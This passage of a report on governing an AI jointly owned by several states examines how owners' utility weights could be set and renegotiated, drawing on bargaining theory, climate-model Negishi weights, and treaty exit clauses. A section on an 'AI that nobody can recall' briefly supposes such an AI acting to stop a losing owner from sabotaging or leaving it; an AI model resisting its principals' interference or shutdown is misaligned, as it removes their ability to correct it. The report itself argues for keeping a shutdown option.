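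Fixed weights are also risky when the states misjudge which decisions the AI will face. If they chose a weight of 0.29 because they were sure both menus would come up, and the second never did, A would get nothing and B would get 10. An AI that applied the worst-off rule to each decision would have given them 7 each.

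## How the starting weights could be set

An AI with fixed weights and a pooled forecast keeps its owners' starting weights for as long as it runs. Under negotiable reinforcement learning, the weights change with the evidence, but the AI still needs starting weights. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Critch's provides them. Giving two states equal weights means nothing until their utilities are measured on the same scale.

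Suppose the AI can serve state A fully (10, 0), carry out a compromise (7, 7) or serve state B fully (0, 10). With weights of one half each, the compromise scores 7 and the other options score 5. If A multiplies all its utilities by three, its preferences stay the same, but the options become (30, 0), (21, 7) and (0, 10). Serving A fully now scores 15 and the compromise 14, so the AI serves A. The states therefore have to agree on the scale along with the weights, or find a rule that works on any scale.

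### Giving every state the same range

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then add the results. On the menu, the compromise scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and each extreme scores 1. Tripling A's utilities no longer has an effect, because the rule then divides them by 30 instead of 10. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives as one reason for scaling that nobody can overshadow the others by reporting enormous utilities.

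A state can still gain from subtler misreporting. Suppose the compromise is worth only 4 to each state, and the AI breaks the tie between the two extremes in A's favour. If B claims that the compromise is worth 7 to it, the compromise scores 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and wins, so B gets 4 instead of nothing.

Dhillon and Mertens derived their rule by weakening the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of Arrow's conditions is that a group's choice between two options may depend only on how its members rank those two. Brandl considers two members who rank two options in opposite ways and both place a third option in between. Under Arrow's condition, the group must rank the third option in the same place whether both members find it nearly as good as their favourite or nearly as bad as their worst. A joint AI that obeyed the condition could not distinguish a compromise worth 9 to each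 state from one worth 1. Brandl's own rule scales the members' utilities to the same range and adds them, and it averages their forecasts.

The problem with range scaling is that the weights depend entirely on each state's best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose engineers discover that the AI could also produce (−20, 0), which neither state would choose. A's utilities now run from −20 to 10, so the rule divides differences in A's utility by 30, but still divides differences in B's by 10.

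| Option | A's scaled utility | B's scaled utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A fully | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Compromise | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Serve B fully | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| The new option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI drops the compromise and serves B only because something terrible for A has become possible. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing such options can affect the result. Dhillon and Mertens avoid the problem by assuming that the list of options already includes the best and worst that could ever happen to each person.

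### Which outcomes to include

Peitler and Schlag show that reasonable axioms can support scaling over either the options on the current menu or everything possible in the setting. In an example they borrow, option X gives four kindergarten children 1,001 toys each, and a fifth child dies of an illness. Option Y gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If only these two options count, each of the four gains a full point from X, and X wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy is worth almost nothing, and Y wins.

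On a menu of two options, range scaling is a majority vote, because every state that has a preference contributes exactly one point. An AI that scaled each menu separately would therefore count a minor inconvenience to one state as heavily as a threat to another's survival. With three states, it could also favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, as majority voting can. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any method of this general kind can produce such a cycle when applied to one menu at a time.

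Scaling over everything possible avoids these cycles, but the states must then negotiate the list of possible outcomes. Suppose A's worst outcome is defeat in a war, which it rates at −990, and B's is losing control of the AI, which it rates at 0. A's range is then 1,000 and B's is 10, so a unit of A's utility counts only a hundredth as much as a unit of B's. This is reasonable if the AI will also make decisions about war, since A's wishes would then count fully where A has most at stake. But if the treaty confines the AI to running a dam, A has given up nearly all its influence over the dam and received nothing in return. Each state would therefore want to leave the outcomes it fears most off the list and include those its partner fears most.

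### Variance scaling

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that range scaling has any special claim to fairness, because other rules treat people just as symmetrically. One such rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes the utilities of all the options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods* replies that such rules can be compared by how well they give each party an "equal say". The paper focuses on someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but it also applies the idea to people with different preferences. It favours scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so this method takes account of every option, not only the best and worst.

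Suppose an AI has 100 possible policies. B cares only about who controls a disputed island, so it rates 50 of them at 0 and 50 at 10. A rates one policy at 0, one at 10, 49 at 4.5 and 49 at 5.5. Both states' ratings have the same range, but in an ordinary decision A usually has only one point at stake while B has ten, so B nearly always gets its way under range scaling. Variance scaling divides each state's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is about 0.86 for A and 5 for B. This reduces B's stake in the same decision to about 1.7 times A's.

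Variance scaling does not solve the problem of the terrible extra option. If we add (−20, 0) to the menu and count all four options equally, serving B fully scores about 2.28 and the compromise about 2.20, so the AI again serves B. In terms of the original utilities, A's weight is about 0.27 under variance scaling and 0.25 under range scaling, both below the 0.3 needed for the AI to choose the compromise. Variance scaling also depends on how we count policies, because listing two nearly identical versions of one policy changes the variance but not the range.

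*Statistical normalization methods* deals with the counting problem by weighting each set of options by its prior probability, which is how likely the decision-maker thought they were to face it before seeing any evidence. This works for one person, but two owner states may disagree about what their AI is likely to face, and the article accepts that any such comparison between people has to assume a single set of probabilities. The states would therefore need a shared forecast before they could calculate the weights, and if they had one, they would have much less reason to use negotiable reinforcement learning.

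The states could use the method without deciding whose preferences are really stronger, because the article allows for a common scale used only to reach an equitable agreement.

### The weights implied by a bargain

The states could instead start from what each would get if they failed to agree on a joint AI, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point. On the menu, if both states would get 0 without a deal, the compromise gives a product of 7 × 7 = 49, while a fair coin toss for control gives 5 × 5 = 25.

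We can work out the weights that would lead the AI to the same result. Suppose A gains a from the best policy and B gains b. A small change that raises A's gain by x and lowers B's by y changes the product by about bx − ay. If no such change can increase the product, then the policy also maximizes a weighted sum in which A's weight is to B's as b is to a. In other words,

w₁ : w₂ = 1/(U₁ − d₁) : 1/(U₂ − d₂),

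where U₁ and U₂ are the states' expected utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

This rule needs no common scale. If A triples its utilities, its gain from the compromise becomes 21 while B's stays at 7. The weights change from one half each to 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and the AI still chooses the compromise. Adding the option (−20, 0) has no effect, as long as the disagreement point stays the same. The rule also works when the states' forecasts differ, because each state can calculate its gain with its own forecast.

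A state with a good alternative does better under this rule. Suppose A could get 6 by building its own AI and B would still get nothing. The product of their gains is now largest under a lottery with a two-in-three chance of the compromise and a one-in-three chance of serving A fully, which gives A an expected 8 and B about 4.67. A gains only 2 over its alternative, so its weight rises to 0.7 and B's falls to 0.3. At those weights the compromise and serving A fully tie, so the weights alone don't determine the lottery. Critch suggests altering the owners' utilities slightly so that the edge of the achievable set becomes a curve with a single best point for each pair of weights.

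He also warns that an owner has an incentive to exaggerate its alternative. If A's alternative is really worth 0 but A convinces B that it is worth 6, A's expected result rises from 7 to 8 and B's falls from 7 to 4.67. Governments could probably check some of these claims, for example by estimating a rival's computing power, but it would be harder to check how much a rival values going alone. Theorists are also divided over whether the disagreement point should reflect what each state could threaten to do.

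Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, compares bargaining with scaling for agents who cannot communicate but may still cooperate. He prefers bargaining because scaling can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. For example, under range scaling the extra option led the AI to serve B fully, so A would refuse to sign if it could get even 1 on its own. He also finds that Nash's solution isn't always stable when there are more than two parties, since some of them may do better by making a separate agreement.

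Another limitation, which Peitler and Schlag point out, is that no single ranking of lotteries that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions always produces Nash's solution. The weights the solution implies change with the options. The states would do better to apply the rule once, to the AI's whole policy, and write the resulting weights into the treaty, to avoid the losses that come from changing weights between decisions.

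### Population, payment and the equality of states

Governments usually argue about influence in more familiar terms. A large country may want weights based on population, the country that pays most may want weights based on contributions, and a small country may insist on equal weights for all sovereign states. Suppose A has a fifth of the two states' combined population but pays three quarters of the AI's costs. If both states' utilities run from 0 to 10 on the original menu, these three principles lead to three different outcomes.

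| Basis for the weights | A's weight | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.20 | serves B fully |
| Equality of states | 0.50 | carries out the compromise |
| Contribution | 0.75 | serves A fully |

All of these principles still require a common scale, because the AI has to multiply each weight by a utility. Population weights are usually justified by the principle that each person's welfare should count equally, but a government's utilities don't measure its citizens' welfare. One government could have four times the population of another and be no more affected by how the AI runs the dam.

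Bargaining may already give more weight to states that contribute more. A state that can pay for most of the AI can probably also afford its own, which gives it a better alternative to joining and therefore a larger weight under Nash's rule. If the treaty also increased its weight because of its payments, the state would benefit twice from the same wealth.

If the states used money as the common scale they need, the AI would tend to favour the rich ones. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two people bargaining over an object worth 100 dollars to one and 50 to the other. If those amounts are what each would pay, it seems reasonable to give the object to the person who values it at 100. A rule that ignores scale would treat the case as if both valued it at 50. But a rich state can offer more than a poor one for something that would benefit them equally. Climate economists have been arguing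 about this problem for years.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Economists use integrated assessment models, which represent the economy and the climate together, to estimate how far and how fast the world should cut emissions. Some divide the world into regions and maximize a weighted sum of the regions' welfare. These models are the nearest practical precedent for an AI that does the same for its owner states.

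The models usually assume that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. With equal weights for everyone, the best plan would therefore include huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Many modellers considered this politically unrealistic and a distraction from climate policy. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes one group as writing that climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

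They found a solution in a theorem by the economist Takashi Negishi. He proved in 1960 that the outcome of a competitive market also maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. In this sum, each person's weight is 1 divided by their marginal utility, which is the benefit they would get from one more dollar. Stanton explains how the modellers calculate the weights:

1. They run the model with no trade or transfers between regions.
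2. For each region and period, they work out the marginal utility of consumption and take 1 divided by that number as the weight.
3. They put these weights into the model and run it again.

Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, a popular choice in these models. Marginal utility is then 1 divided by consumption, so a person's weight equals their consumption. Someone in a region where annual consumption is 50,000 dollars per person gets 25 times the weight of someone in a region where it is 2,000. An extra dollar raises the poorer person's utility 25 times as much, but the weights cancel this out, so moving money from the richer person to the poorer one doesn't raise the weighted total. Stanton quotes one modeller who described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights".

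Stanton's main objection is that this keeps the existing distribution of income in place. The model gives more weight to the welfare of people in rich regions, and modellers then present the resulting plan as optimal for the world. She also finds the method inconsistent, because the models give a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer generation, usually the present one, but not when it goes to a poorer region. And because modellers tend to describe the weights in technical language, such as "equalizing the shadow price of capital", she thinks most people who use the results don't know the weights are there.

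Some economists reply that the weights only help them simulate a market. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) quotes William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known models, and a co-author as saying that they do not see their solution as the work of a "world central planner". That is a fair defence of a simulation, but the designers of a joint AI could not use it, because their system would actually allocate benefits between states.

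Changing the weights over time also causes a problem. Nordhaus and Zili Yang recalculated them for every period, so that a transfer between regions would never raise the weighted sum. Lang summarizes later research showing that recalculating the weights changes how much the regions save and that the result isn't Pareto-optimal. Negishi's original weights avoid this problem because each person keeps the same weight throughout.

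Several widely used models, including MERGE, REMIND, WITCH and Nordhaus's RICE, still use Negishi weights. Others, such as FUND and a modified version of PAGE, can give extra weight to costs and benefits in poorer regions. A modeller can also count everyone's welfare equally and state any political limits separately, as Lang does. If large transfers are impossible, the modeller forbids them without changing the weights.

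Lang tested how much this matters by running RICE both ways, without transfers in either case. When he required one carbon price for the whole world, equal weights raised the price for 2025 by about 15 per cent. When he let prices differ, rich regions paid more and poor regions less, and total emissions were 21 per cent lower than with Negishi weights. The worldwide price rose mainly because of Africa, the region that climate change harms most in the model. Africa's preferred price was more than twice that of the United States, but Negishi weights give its people little influence because they are poor. Lang says the Negishi result behaves like "one dollar, one vote", and the equal-weight result roughly like "one person, one vote".

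Negotiators over a joint AI could separate weights from limits in the same way. If A's parliament would never approve payments to B above a certain level, the negotiators can write that limit into the treaty. If they instead raised A's weight until the payments stopped, A would also gain influence over every other decision. Stanton recommends showing policymakers the results with and without Negishi weights. The states could likewise have the AI's planner calculate its policy under several sets of weights before they choose one.

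### Why a share of the votes is not a weight

Most international organisations avoid measuring utility and give their members votes instead. In the International Monetary Fund, every member has the same small number of basic votes, plus further votes in proportion to its financial quota, which depends largely on the size of its economy. The system therefore weights members partly equally and partly by contribution. The original Intelsat, which several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, tied votes to investment, and the United States began with a majority.

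*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a report by the research institute Forethought, suggests Intelsat as a precedent for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The report does not claim that such a project is the best approach. A more detailed proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would tie votes to ownership and give the United States 52 per cent.

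If a simple majority decides everything, a state with 52 per cent of the votes can choose (10, 0) from the menu every time. If that state instead has a weight of 0.52, serving it fully scores 5.2 and the compromise scores 7, so the AI chooses the compromise. The largest owner would therefore lose control if votes were turned directly into weights.

A small share of the votes can also give a state more power than an equal weight would. The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the IMF, but the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. A weight of one sixth would give it no such power, and the AI would choose the policy on the menu that fully serves the other state. To protect a state as a veto does, the treaty would also have to guarantee that the AI's policy will never leave that state worse off, by the state's own forecast, than having no deal.

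## Whether the losing state would keep to the agreement

Every state may prefer a policy to no deal at first, but a few years later the policy can be much worse than no deal for one of them. This matters most under negotiable reinforcement learning, where a state that forecasts poorly can lose almost all its influence over the AI. Critch and Russell expect contracts that settle bets to make negotiations more successful, but only if the owners stay "willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled". Their model assumes that the owners will comply, because they can't interfere once the AI has started.

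### Consent before and after the bet

In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet. If the cake is red, the robot gives it all to Alice, so she gets 30 and Bob gets nothing. Halving it would leave her with 20, so no change would benefit both of them. The same is true of any policy that follows the theorem, because it keeps maximizing a weighted sum after every history. As long as both weights are above zero, no alternative would be better for one owner and no worse for the other. However one-sided the result, the owners would therefore have no reason to agree to change it.

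But Bob may gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose either owner can start the destructive race for the cake, in which the winner gets 25 and the loser gets nothing. If both think they are equally likely to win, Bob expects 12.5 from racing and nothing from keeping to the agreement. Alice also expects only 12.5 from a race, so she would rather give him half the cake. If the loser can always get half by threatening to race, the bet always ends in an even split, worth only 20 to each owner.

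According to Fearon (1995), one of the main reasons states end up in wars that both would rather avoid is that they may be unable to promise credibly to uphold a bargain both prefer. The usual remedy is the threat of losing future cooperation. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of an informal understanding about spy satellites, in which neither side shoots down the other's because it would then lose its own. This threat works only on a state that still has something to lose, and an owner with 1 per cent of the weight gets so little from the joint AI that it would lose little if cooperation ended.

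The states can again renegotiate by consent if a government changes its mind. Suppose Bob takes new advice before the robot sees the cake and now agrees with Alice that the cake has a 90 per cent chance of being red. He now expects only 3 from the bet. Both owners would do better with a policy that ignores the colour, which could give Alice an expected 28 and Bob 4. The original policy was efficient under the owners' initial forecasts but no longer is. A treaty should therefore at least let the states amend the AI's policy whenever they all agree.

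### Why the loser may not think it has lost

The AI can reduce an owner's weight without first persuading that owner that its forecast was wrong. Suppose state A thinks an event happens 60 per cent of the time, state B is certain that the figure is 50 per cent, and the AI records the event in 138 of 230 checks. If the states started with equal weights, A's weight is now about 103 times B's. B's forecast gave only about a 0.15 per cent chance of 138 or more events, but B can still attribute the result to bad luck.

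B may also suspect that the instruments were tampered with. Suppose it had always thought there was a 1 per cent chance that someone would rig the readings so that the event seemed to happen 60 per cent of the time. The 230 checks that gave A nearly all the influence should also raise B's estimate of that chance to about 51 per cent, so B would think it had probably been cheated.

Critch and Russell's model can represent such suspicions, because each owner has its own beliefs about how the world produces the AI's observations. If B had included the 1 per cent chance of tampering in its forecast, A's lead would be about 51 to 1 instead of 103 to 1, and B would still have lost almost all its influence. Readings altered to match A's world look exactly like genuine readings from it, so B loses weight even if its suspicion is correct. A also has a motive to tamper, so it is important that both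 states can inspect the sensors.

Inspection won't necessarily keep B in the agreement, though. A loser that blames bad luck expects to recover, as the losing owner in the frozen lake experiment did until late in the run. If B's weight has fallen to 0.2 and it still believes the figure is 50 per cent, it expects its weight to match A's after about 70 more checks. If honest readings persuade B that A was right, B will expect its weight to keep falling and will have a stronger reason to leave.

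### What states do when agreements turn against them

States rarely withdraw from treaties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* counts 1,546 withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member this way. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts only cases where one state leaves while others remain bound, and finds 572 from 1945 to 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications.

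These figures offer only limited reassurance. Many treaties ask little of their members, and few of those counted here are likely to have transferred control over something as important as a very powerful AI from one member to another. A state that dislikes a treaty can also often break it quietly instead of leaving. Helfer (2005) points out that withdrawal is public, whereas states can hide many violations. A state that was losing influence over a joint AI might stay in the agreement while secretly building its own system.

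In Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from formal international organizations between 1914 and 2022. They found that states were significantly more likely to leave when their government's preferences had moved away from the average member's, or when their power was declining. A state would be in much the same position if the AI it co-owned increasingly served somebody else.

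About two thirds of these withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, and half of the states that left later returned. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to pressure other members into changing their behaviour, and rejoined after they did. A losing owner might threaten to withdraw for the same reason, as Bob did with the race. It would have more leverage than most members of a large organization, because a joint AI might have only two or three owners. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also note that an organization may collapse sooner when founding members leave.

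The remaining members of a treaty do tend to penalise a state that leaves. Schmidt compares how treaty members and non-members behaved towards a state before and after it withdrew. In the seven years after a withdrawal, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it, while non-members showed no such reaction. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of forces in 1966, its allies had known that it intended to go, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it. Such a penalty might deter a government that was mildly dissatisfied with a trade treaty, but it seems far too small to deter one that believed it was losing control of its own security.

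### Exit and escape clauses

Most treaties let their members withdraw or suspend some of their obligations. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 per cent of the agreements in a random sample allow withdrawal and 19 per cent allow suspension of some obligations. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no time limit and neither kind of clause. An AI treaty that bound its owners forever would therefore be unusual.

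Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. States will promise more if they know they can leave when things go badly, but if leaving is too easy, their partners have less reason to invest in the agreement. Exit clauses usually require notice, most often six or twelve months.

It is less clear what leaving a joint AI would mean than what leaving a trade treaty means. A state that leaves a trade treaty regains control of its own tariffs, but it can't withdraw its share of an AI. If the treaty lets the remaining owner keep the system, the departing state gives up whatever influence it had left and faces a powerful AI that no longer serves it at all, so the right to leave is worth very little. If it requires the system to shut down, the losing state can threaten to leave and deprive the winner of all the AI's benefits, which would undo the bet.

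A milder option is an escape clause, which would let a state suspend the AI's authority over a particular matter for a limited time without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that face unpredictable political pressure at home. They find that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and help them last longer, provided that using one carries a moderate penalty.

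In the dam example, suppose state B loses 1 unit from the AI's decisions in an ordinary year and 10 in a very bad one, and would lose 8 by leaving the treaty. Judging by these losses alone, B would leave only in a very bad year.

| Price of suspending the AI's decision | Ordinary year (loss of 1) | Very bad year (loss of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B suspends it | B suspends it |
| 3 | B accepts it | B suspends it |
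| 9 | B accepts it | B leaves the treaty |

Any price between 1 and 8 keeps B in the treaty and saves the clause for emergencies.

States may not keep accepting a penalty for using an escape clause. Under the original world trade agreement, members used the main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed or accept retaliation, but Helfer reports that both came to play only a trivial role. Governments relied instead on showing that their circumstances met certain criteria, a claim other members could challenge. A joint AI could impose the penalty automatically by reducing the weight of the state that used the clause. But that would hardly deter an owner whose weight was already close to zero, and such an owner is the most likely to use the clause.

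### The price of keeping the loser in

The states could also change the bet so that the loser always has a reason to stay in the agreement. The table compares several versions of the bet for Alice and Bob's cake.

| Arrangement | What each owner expects beforehand | What the loser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full bet | 27 | 0 |
| Even split a quarter of the time, otherwise the bet | 25.25 | 5 on average |
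| Even split five eighths of the time, otherwise the bet | about 22.6 | 12.5 on average |
| Even split every time | 20 | 20 |
| Even split plus a bet in money worth 8.75 | 27 | 11.25 |

A floor, or guaranteed minimum for the loser, lowers each owner's expected payoff by 0.35 units for every unit guaranteed. If the loser could expect 12.5 units from a race, the floor must be at least that high, and the owners then keep only about 2.6 of the 7 units that the full bet would have added to an even split. Each owner will also think that the floor mostly protects the other. Alice, for example, sees a 90 per cent chance that she will have to give up units to provide it.

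Guaranteeing a state a minimum weight protects it less reliably than guaranteeing it a minimum result. If Bob's weight can't fall below 0.2, the robot still gives Alice all of a red cake, because this scores 0.8 × 30 = 24 and halving it scores 20. Bob gets nothing until the minimum reaches one third, and above that the robot always halves the cake, which removes the bet. A minimum weight works better when an AI makes many different decisions. At a weight of 0.2, the AI will favour B whenever B would gain more than four times what A would lose. At 0.01, B would have to gain more than 99 times as much.

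The most direct way to protect the agreement would be to tie each state's floor to what it could get by leaving. But this would also reward a state for keeping a rival AI ready, since a better alternative would entitle it to a higher floor. The states might then continue the race that they had built a joint AI to avoid.

**Caps on the stakes.** The quarter-time split in the table relies on a random draw. If Bob loses the draw, he still gets nothing and could leave, just as he could after losing the full bet. The owners can avoid this if the robot has several cakes to divide. Suppose there are four cakes of the same colour, and the owners' utilities from each cake add up. If the robot bets with three and always halves the fourth, each owner expects 25.25 per cake, as before, but the loser is now certain of half a cake. The robot should divide the shared cake last, so that the loser still has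 something to gain by staying after the bets.

For a joint AI, this would mean letting the weights shift for some decisions but not others. The states might, for example, let forecasts affect how the AI divides new electricity supplies but keep the weights fixed for defence. They would lose some of the gains they expected from betting, but neither would risk its security on its forecast.

The weights could also return to their original values after a fixed term of a few years. At the dam, A puts the chance of a wet spring at 70 per cent and B puts it at 40 per cent. If A's weight starts at 0.5, it will stay between 0.11 and 0.84 over three springs, but ten springs could leave either state with less than 1 per cent of the weight. With a short term, neither state can keep what it wins for long, so each expects to gain less from being right.

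Coffee exporters used fixed terms to settle a similar dispute. Koremenos (2019) recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporter a quota that also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries, whose production was growing rapidly, wanted quotas that could change. They could agree because the quotas would expire. The members changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos argues that a series of short agreements can sustain cooperation better than one permanent agreement when conditions are hard to predict.

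The precedent of coffee quotas is encouraging, but a country with a smaller quota still had its farms when the next negotiation began. A state that had relied on a joint AI for ten years might no longer have the engineers or computing power to build its own. If the AI had meanwhile made the state's rival much stronger, the state could get worse terms than the expiring ones.

The owners can settle a bet with a side payment of money instead of a shift in control of the AI. Suppose Alice and Bob always halve the cake but also bet a sum of money that is worth 8.75 units of utility to either of them, whether won or lost. The winner ends up with 28.75 and the loser with 11.25. Each is 90 per cent sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 28.75 + 0.1 × 11.25 = 27, the same as from the full bet. On these assumptions, the owners keep the whole expected gain, and the loser does far better than under the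 full bet.

The losing state still has to pay, and the history of trade compensation suggests that it might not. The states could deposit the money with a third party in advance. But they may not be able to deposit as much as they expect to gain from controlling a very powerful AI, and losing the same sum would hurt a poorer state more than a rich one. Payments therefore work better for an AI that runs a dam than for one that affects its owners' survival.

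### An AI that nobody can recall

All these remedies assume that a state can leave. If no one could recall or interfere with the AI, Bob's wish to leave would make no difference. He could not use the race as a threat, so the bet would hold and each owner could expect the full 27. Such an AI would let states make promises they can't later break, which they usually have no way to do.

An AI that nobody could recall would also make the first negotiation harder. In Fearon's 1998 model, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. When they care more about the future, they have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. Making the AI impossible to recall would remove the enforcement problem, so all the difficulty would be in the bargaining. A state might tolerate a small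 difference in the starting weights for five years but not forever.

The evidence from treaties fits this. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that, in a random sample of agreements, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Some of that difference may be due to the subjects that states choose to settle permanently. Delay would be particularly dangerous if each government kept developing its own AI during the talks. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that escape clauses reduce the problem, because states argue less over the original terms if they know they can sometimes depart from them later.

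Some states might refuse to sign. A permanent agreement may attract a government that trusts its forecasts, since it expects its weight to rise, but a government that doubts its own forecasters has more to fear. Tingley finds that when an actor could lose bargaining strength later, the more it values the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful conflict now. A small state with poor data might therefore prefer a race it could still influence to an agreement that would gradually take away its say. Even after signing, it could try to sabotage the system or build another. An AI that gave nearly all its weight to the other owner would usually have reason to stop this, so making the agreement unbreakable could replace a dispute between the two states with one between the losing state and the AI.

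A permanent AI also can't be corrected if it malfunctions. In the cake example, binding the owners gives each of them 7 units more than an even split. A 1 per cent chance of a malfunction that lost each of them 700 units, and that they could have prevented by switching the robot off, would cancel that gain. If an AI could cause a catastrophe, the states would probably want to keep the ability to switch it off.

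The states could require both governments to agree before the AI was shut down. That would stop a loser from shutting it down just because it had lost, and would still let the states act together against a fault that threatened them both. But if the fault harmed only the losing state, the winner could refuse. The loser would have to prove that the AI was malfunctioning, when the winner might think it was only doing what they had agreed.

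## Whether states can supply what the theorems assume

This report has so far treated each owner state as a single decision-maker with settled aims and a definite forecast, which it reports honestly and its partners know. Real governments fall short of this in several ways. Under the most detailed plan for an internationally owned AI, they would cast votes instead of reporting aims and forecasts.

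### Aims that change with the government

Suppose state A's government wants electricity from the shared dam and its opposition wants irrigation. If the treaty records the government's utilities, the AI will keep pursuing electricity after the opposition wins an election. The states could instead have the AI serve whichever government is in office, since Critch's theorem lets an owner's utility depend on anything that happens, including elections. But if the AI could give the electricity party a utility of 10 and the irrigation party only 6, it would score higher when the electricity party won. The treaty would then have to stop the AI from helping that party win elections.

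A parliament may also have no consistent aims to report. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking and meet a few other mild conditions, unless one person's ranking always prevails. In practice a president or a cabinet decides which aims to report, and the AI would serve that president or cabinet.

The impossibility theorem about groups with one forecast and one utility function also applies within a state. If A's parties differ in both aims and forecasts, A cannot act as a single rational owner and respect everything its parties agree on, unless it follows only one of them. A state that looks like a single owner has therefore probably given up some of the efficiency the joint AI was supposed to secure.

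The treaty could avoid this by treating each party as an owner, because Critch's results hold for any number of owners, combined in any order. Suppose A's two parties split its weight of 0.5 equally, and one gives a wet spring a 90 per cent chance while the other gives it 50 per cent. Their average is A's usual 70 per cent.

| Owner | Chance of a wet spring | Weight before | Weight after a wet spring |
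|---|---|---|---|
| A's first party | 90% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| A's second party | 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| State B | 40% | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A's total rises to 0.64, as it did when A reported a single forecast of 70 per cent. But the wet spring has also moved influence from one of A's parties to the other without a vote in A, and few parliaments would ratify an arrangement that allows this.

Agencies within the same government also disagree about facts. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, while the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate. A president can act without settling such a dispute, but a joint AI that uses each owner's forecast needs a probability for every series of observations it might make. The government would have to choose one agency's forecast, average them or report a range. The government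 might also refuse to report anything because it feared exposing its spies.

### Why lasting disagreement is puzzling

Critch assumes that the owners' forecasts are common knowledge, meaning that each owner knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows its own, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

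An example based on one by the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis shows why. A third country has hidden a laboratory at one of nine sites, and states A and B initially consider each site equally likely. They want to know whether the laboratory is at site 3 or 4, the two sites near the border. A's satellites can only narrow the location down to sites 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B's informant can only narrow it down to sites 1–4, sites 5–8 or site 9. Each state knows what the other's source can distinguish, but not what it reported.

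The laboratory is in fact at site 1. A therefore knows that it is at one of sites 1–3 and gives the border a one-in-three chance. B knows that it is at one of sites 1–4 and gives the border an even chance. They then take turns to announce their probabilities:

1. A announces one third. It would have announced the same if its satellites had pointed to sites 4–6, so B learns nothing it can use and announces one half.
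2. A works out that B's informant must have reported sites 1–4. If A's satellites had pointed to sites 4–6, A would now be certain of site 4. Instead it announces one third again.
3. B can now rule out site 4, so it changes its own figure to one third.

Neither state has shown the other any evidence. A persuaded B only by repeating its announcement, because B could work out what A would have announced if the facts had been different. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that exchanges of this kind end in agreement whenever the two sides share a prior and the set of things each could have learned is finite.

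Critch's owners have supposedly been through all this and still disagree, so by Aumann's theorem they cannot have started from the same prior. In his interview with Critch, Filan asked whether the set-up of two people disagreeing wasn't "crazy". He also mentioned *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, in which the economist Robin Hanson argues that rational people can have different priors only if they also disagree about how they came by them. If state A realised that it expected rain only because of who happened to train its first hydrologists, it would have little reason to prefer its own prior to B's.

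Critch answered that neither of Aumann's conditions comes close to describing real people. People differ in genes and culture, and they form their basic outlook before they have met many people from elsewhere. He also doubted that they often have common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might reach a testable prediction, such as whether a lack of privacy will leave people distressed, and then go home without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In Critch's experience, people who seem to disagree persistently can always uncover some confusion or difference in information if they keep talking.

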